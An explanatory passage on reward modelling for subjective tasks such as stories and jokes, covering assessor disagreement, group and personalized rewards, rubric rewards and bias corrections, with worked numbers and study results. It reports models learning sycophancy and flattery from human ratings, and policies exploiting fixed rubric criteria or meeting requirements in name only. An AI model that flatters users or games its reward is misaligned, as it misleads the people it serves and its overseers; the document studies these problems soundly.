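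Choices alone provide some evidence of the range of scores readers would give a story, because the story is compared with others. Suppose every reader gives a steady story 0, a weak story −1 and a strong story +1, while half give a divisive story +2 and the other half −2.

| | Wins against the weak story | Wins against each other | Wins against the strong story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady story | 73% | 50% | 27% |
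| Divisive story | 61% | 50% | 39% |

A divisive story loses to weak stories and beats strong ones surprisingly often, and a reward model can fit that pattern by predicting a wider range of scores for the story. But a long story that many assessors skim would produce the same pattern. Without repeated judgments, the predicted range may reflect carelessness as well as taste.

Padmakumar and colleagues tried a cheaper approach that keeps a single score but adjusts it for likely disagreement. They had Llama 3 70B, an open language model, judge each training pair ten times. If it chose the first answer *k* times, the pair got a margin of

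$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

and the loss became −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected) − *m*). A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1 and an even split gives 0. If the chosen answer already leads by 0.8, the loss is 0.37 with no margin and 0.80 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart only where the simulated voters agreed.

In the researchers' test of 150 pairs, the correlation with people's estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several acceptable answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer. The improvement is small for a test of this size. Ten answers from one language model are also a doubtful substitute for ten people, as the researchers acknowledge.

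### One score per group, and who decides between them

If the developer knows which group each assessor belongs to, the reward model can output a separate score for each group. The developer can then train a policy for each group if the product can give thriller readers and literary readers different stories. If everyone gets the same story, the developer needs a rule for combining the scores.

The scores below are invented, and thriller readers make up 70% of the audience.

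| Story | Thriller readers | Literary readers | Weighted average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden letters | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.10 | −1.0 |
| Quiet ending | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Quiet, with one discovery | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.6 |

Maximizing the average score selects the story with the hidden letters, which literary readers dislike, but maximizing the lowest score protects the worst-off group by selecting the story that both groups like moderately well.

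The worst-off rule is appealing, but it requires scores that are comparable between the two groups, and Bradley–Terry scores aren't. Adding 3 to every literary score wouldn't change any prediction about what literary readers will choose, but it would make the hidden letters win under this rule. The developer can reduce this problem by setting each group's average score for the starting policy's stories to 0. The rule then maximizes the smaller of the two groups' improvements over that policy.

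The scale remains a problem because random clicks shrink score differences. A group with many careless assessors will seem to gain little from any story, so the rule may mostly favor that group's preferences. The rule also ignores the size of the groups, so 1% of the readers can block a story that everybody else loves. A compromise is to maximize the average while requiring every group's score to stay above some minimum. The developer has to decide what minimum is fair, because the labels don't determine it.

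### Learning one person's taste

Group averages often describe individuals poorly. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men prefer the story with the hidden letters. A developer who knows only a reader's gender can guess that reader's choice correctly 60% of the time. If each reader picks their favorite kind of story 90% of the time, a developer who knows the reader's favorite kind can guess correctly 90% of the time.

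PRISM was designed to support this kind of learning. Participants described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI system to behave, then held conversations in which up to four chatbots answered each opening message. They rated the replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the chatbot whose reply they rated highest. They gave 68,371 ratings in total, about 46 each.

Two years later, 530 of these people returned to help test what a model could learn from their ratings. Kirk and colleagues compared four versions of Llama: the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, one trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, one trained on the same ratings with each person's identity attached, and one given a written description of the user. The fourth version came in two sizes, and its description gave either basic demographics or a summary of the person's past preferences.

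The researchers trained the pooled and personalized versions with direct preference optimization, so neither had a separate reward model. In the personalized version, person *i*'s message begins with a learned code as long as ten tokens:

$$e_i = \sum_k w_{ik} V_k$$

Everyone shares the components *V*, and the weights *w* set how much each component applies to person *i*. The model can therefore learn something like a taste for brevity from many people at once, and each person's ratings only have to set the weights. Training also included a generic code for people with no ratings.

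Each participant talked to all four versions side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times, once each about a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing.

| Version | First reply chosen | Rating compared with ordinary model (0–100 scale) | Weekly price compared with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
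| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on human ratings helped, but attaching each person's identity added little. When people chose one of the two trained versions, they chose the personalized one about 53% of the time. The difference in ratings was statistically significant, while the difference in final rankings wasn't. (The prices are what people said they would pay for a subscription, and no money changed hands.)

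This doesn't show that tastes are nearly uniform. Forty-six ratings may be too few to learn someone's taste, and another method might learn more from them. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly, because what people ask about partly reveals what they like. And the study had no task devoted to stories or jokes, where tastes may differ more. Still, a developer should train a good pooled model first and use a personalized version only if it performs better.

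### Does personalization flatter people?

One objection to learning from individual users is that people reward flattery. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained versions scored half a point higher than the other two on sycophancy and 0.6 points higher on trying to act like the user's friend. Participants gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait, even after the researchers accounted for length.

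The comparison groups the personalized and pooled versions together, so the increase came from training on ratings in general and is not evidence that personalization leads to more flattery than pooling does. Still, a model fitted to what pleases a particular person clearly has more opportunity to flatter them. People also rewarded concrete, tailored replies about twice as strongly as sycophantic ones, so the ratings did not mainly favor flattery.

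Length had a larger influence. The trained versions' first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. At that rate, 49 extra characters would multiply the odds by 1.25, which is close to the pooled version's advantage of 1.31 times the odds over the ordinary model. The personalized version still had a significant advantage after adjustment for length.

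### Simulated users

Researchers often test personalization on simulated users because real ones are expensive. Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. GPT-4o ranked the real participant's conversations in one condition, and held and ranked its own conversations in the other.

The simulated rankings reflected the overall results well, but when GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, it put the pooled version ahead of the personalized one. This reversed the comparison that would matter most to a developer of personalized models.

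The simulation predicted individual preferences poorly. GPT-4o identified a participant's favorite version 40% of the time from the real conversations and 32% of the time from conversations it simulated, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings identified the version they ranked first 69% of the time. GPT-4o was also more affected than people by where a version appeared on the screen, and its conversations were far more alike than theirs. A newer model might do better. For now, simulated readers seem useful for discarding bad designs early, but not for showing that a model has learned Ruth's taste.

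### Describing readers and stereotyping them

Giving a model a description of the reader takes no training, but it was the least popular approach in PRISM-X, largely because the replies were shorter. Replies based only on demographics had an average rating of 52, and those based on preference summaries averaged 59, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal.

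The more serious objection is stereotyping. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) asked 23 open models to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, with and without instructions to answer as a member of a demographic group. It then compared the answers with real ratings from that group.

On a scale from 0 to 1, Black annotators rated offensiveness 0.052 above the overall average. When instruction-tuned models, the kind developers normally use as judges, were told to answer as a Black person, their ratings rose by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.039. In both cases the models matched the group less well than they had without the instructions. This effect was weaker or absent for intimacy and politeness, and models without instruction tuning generally matched the groups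 better when given such instructions. Nobody has shown the same effect for stories, but a developer who describes a reader to a model as "a woman in her sixties" should expect some caricature.

The best reply is to use the person's own choices as soon as there are any. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which people's past ratings predicted their judgments better than demographics did. A developer can start from the group average and move away from it gradually:

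$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{own share} + k \times \text{group share}}{n + k}$$

Here *n* is the number of choices the person has made and *k* sets how much the group counts. With *k* = 10 and an evenly divided group, the estimate for Ruth is 60% after she picks hidden letters in 4 of 5 pairs and 75% after 40 of 50. PRISM-X participants also preferred methods based on explicit ratings or stated preferences, giving them an average acceptability of 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer tastes from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles.

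### Conditioning on a stated criterion

Readers can also tell a reward model what they want. Jia and colleagues found that existing reward models matched at most about 70% of votes on subjective requests. They trained a model that takes a criterion along with the request and two answers. To create the training data, they had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each answer and used those reasons as criteria. Each pair of answers became two examples with opposite labels, such as one with a criterion that favors the detailed answer and another with a criterion that favors the concise one.

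Their 4-billion-parameter model picked the answer that fitted the criterion about 95% of the time, even though some tests removed part of the criteria or mixed in irrelevant or conflicting ones. GPT-4.1 did so 84% of the time. When the researchers used their model to rank 12 chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 came first under a preference for detailed analysis and last under a preference for concise answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from last to first.

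These figures measure how well a model follows a criterion, which is much easier than predicting someone's taste. GPT-4o had both answers when it wrote the criteria, and a criterion such as "prefers a step-by-step structure" nearly reveals the label when only one answer has steps. Real readers would state their wishes before seeing the stories, and those wishes might not match their choices.

Training a policy this way is also difficult in practice, because the 95% model must be given two answers together. A version that scored each answer separately, trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, averaged only 71%. The researchers point out that a criterion such as "more detailed" has little meaning without another answer for comparison.

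### Modeling one audience for jokes

*Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes a system that learns an audience's taste and selects jokes to match it. The system was entered in a contest to write jokes that contained given words or referred to a headline, and people chose between the entries. For each task, several language models wrote 50 candidate jokes and a preference model picked one.

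They trained that preference model on votes from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare machine-written jokes. A language model first described how the jokes in each pair differed, and the researchers condensed thousands of descriptions into 17 features, including wordplay, exaggeration and dark humor. For a new pair, a language model judges which joke has more of each feature, and a simple regression predicts the winner from those judgments. A developer can easily inspect the learned weights to see, for example, whether an audience dislikes dark humor.

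The table shows the model's accuracy when the training and test votes came from different audiences. Guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Reddit votes | Hired assessors | Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Hired assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

Training on Reddit votes barely helped the model predict the other two audiences' preferences, even though it predicted Reddit's best. The datasets had different jokes as well as different voters, so taste may not fully explain this result.

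The system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. Tikhonov and Ivanov had planned to adapt it to the contest's judges, but the organizers' schedule didn't allow that, so they adapted it to Humor Arena's visitors instead. The system may have placed well more because of the 50 candidate jokes than because of how it chose among them. To find out, the researchers would have had to enter jokes picked at random from the same candidates.

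### Written criteria in the reward

A rubric reward replaces some or all of the learned score with a weighted sum:

$$R(s) = \sum_k w_k c_k(s)$$

Each *c* is a judge's score for one written criterion, and each *w* is its weight. Suppose the criteria are how well the story prepares its ending, whether it has a twist, and how good its prose is, and the weights fitted to Ruth's choices are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The letters story scores 0.5, 1 and 0.5, for a weighted total of 1.55. The quiet story scores 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 1.30. A developer who thinks Ruth overvalues twists can lower that weight to 0.3. The letters story's total then drops to 0.95, below the quiet story's unchanged 1.30.

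Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long statement of how the models should behave, into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models, Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS, scored answers on the criteria and also ranked the answers overall, using the constitution as a guide. The researchers fitted the weights to those rankings, so the labels came from AI.

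The fitted reward for Gemma gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see Gemma's bias toward sycophancy in the list of weights, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same bias without anyone noticing.

The researchers measured sycophancy by having a model rate the same poem, solution or argument twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Increasing the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, including for arguments, which the researchers had left out of training. Some of the gap remained. They also refitted the weights with a rule that undesirable behaviors could not have a positive weight, and the results were similar. With this rule, nobody has to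 search for individual problems, but somebody has to decide in advance which behaviors are undesirable, which is easy for flattery but hard for plot twists.

A rubric can also block a bias that it can't express. Gaebler and colleagues changed preference labels so that they increasingly favored job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias. Policies trained with the rubric barely changed, because the rubric could record that a model treated men and women differently but not which it favored. For stories, a rubric that can't express a prejudice may also be unable to express a taste for rhythm or subtext. Written criteria missed much of what was predictable in Reddit story votes.

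### Training story writers on a rubric

Policies learn to exploit fixed criteria. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) found this with a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote short fiction. Training on a fixed rubric kept raising the model's reward, but its win rate against the untrained model stopped improving. The stories became more repetitive, and a few contained stray words in other languages. Training on one criterion at a time kept raising the score for that criterion, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell.

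One approach added a new criterion every 100 training steps and gave it half the total weight, with the older criteria sharing the rest. The judge, a frozen copy of the untrained model, compared stories in pairs instead of grading each alone. This approach kept the stories more varied and the win rate rising for over 1,000 steps.

Three professional annotators each judged 500 pairs and preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of comparisons. If there were no ties, that implies a kappa of about 0.53, which is high for fiction. But a clear improvement on a small model is easier to agree about than a choice between two good stories. The human test also had no stories from the fixed-rubric version, so the evidence that the changing rubric beats it comes from language model judges, which preferred the new method's stories in 71%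 of comparisons.

The same team trained the model to answer health questions, where criteria such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment are closer to ground truth. Grading each answer alone produced a gain of 13.4%, nearly as much as the 14.6% from comparing pairs. For stories, grading each one alone gave a win rate of only 56%, compared with 74% for the full method. Motwani and colleagues suggest that a judge can apply a checkable criterion consistently to one text, while a criterion like "a clear plot structure" is easier to judge by comparison.

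Whoever wrote the criteria decided that plot structure matters, and the judge decided what counts as clear, so none of these rubrics is neutral. But an editor can read the criteria and object to them, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model. A developer can also fit the criteria's weights to the intended readers' choices and add a learned score for whatever the criteria miss, though this score can reintroduce biases that the rubric kept out.

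### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Many developers try to subtract a known bias, usually a preference for length. When Lamparth and colleagues applied the heavier of their two length penalties, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the answers became more confident. They call this trading of one bias for another reward bias substitution. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to favor confident answers, so a length penalty is likely to make a policy hedge less.

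The formula for the trained policy shows how this could happen with stories. Suppose a reward model gives long stories 1.0, short stories with a twist 0.6 and short plain stories 0.5, and all three are equally likely before training. With β = 0.1, the trained policy writes long stories 98% of the time. The developer decides that 0.6 of the long stories' score is an undeserved bonus for length and subtracts it.

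| Kind of story | Score before | Share before | Score after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.0 | 97.6% | 0.4 | 9% |
| Short, with a twist | 0.6 | 1.8% | 0.6 | 67% |
| Short, plain | 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 24% |

The slight preference for twists had almost no effect until the developer removed the larger bias. If the starting model had written stories with twists a hundredth as often as other kinds, the same correction would have produced mostly plain stories.

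A test on a fixed set of stories can't reveal this, because the result depends on what the policy writes after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues proved more generally that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of texts, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text.

In a review of 30 published methods for correcting biases, none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another. With five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting. One method cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models, but the four newest of those models had started to give shorter answers higher rewards than longer answers to the same prompt.

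Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy briefly on the corrected reward, or using that reward to pick the best of many outputs, and then measuring several features at once, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They suggest doing this with at least two different starting policies. A developer of a story-writing model could also measure twists, stock names and tidy endings. Because stories have no accuracy to measure, some of the intended readers will have to compare stories written before and after the correction. The developer should also check whether the correction changed the overall scale of the scores, since changing the scale affects the policy in the same way as changing β.

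### Matching the remedy to the task

Many tasks combine a taste with a requirement that a program can check, such as a word limit. If meeting the limit adds 0.3 to the reward and a plot twist adds 0.5, the policy will exceed the limit whenever that makes room for a twist. It is usually safer to give every story that breaks the limit the same low score and use the reward model to rank only the rest. The developer still has to watch for stories that technically meet the requirement but defeat its purpose.

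| Situation | What to try first | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessors' mix differs from the readers' | Reweighting | Each assessor's group and enough labels from every group | The groups don't capture the differences in taste |
| Some kinds of reader are missing from the panel | New recruitment | Access to those readers | Volunteers differ from other readers |
| A few groups disagree and can get different stories | One score per group | Many labels from each group | Individuals differ from their group |
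| A few groups disagree but must share a story | Group scores and an explicit rule | A common zero point and scale | A small or careless group has too much influence |
| Regular users make many choices | Personalization, tested against a pooled model | Identified choices from each user | Flattery, for little gain |
| Users can say what they want | A model that follows stated criteria | Criteria written before users see the outputs | Statements differ from choices |
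| The audience for jokes can't be polled | Many candidates, ranked by a model of a similar audience | Votes from that similar audience | The two audiences laugh at different things |
| Editors can describe much of what they want | A rubric that compares pairs and changes during training | Criteria and a capable judge | The authors' taste, and policies that exploit the wording |
| The reward has a known bias, such as length | A correction, followed by a short training run | New judgments by the intended readers | Another bias grows |
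| A story has a word limit or required names | A program for the requirement and a reward model for the rest | A reliable check | Stories that comply in name only |
| Advice has facts to check and a tone to judge | Factual criteria graded singly, tone compared in pairs | Expert-approved criteria | A pleasant tone makes up for errors |
| Arithmetic, or code with good tests | The check alone | Known answers or thorough tests | The tests miss some errors |
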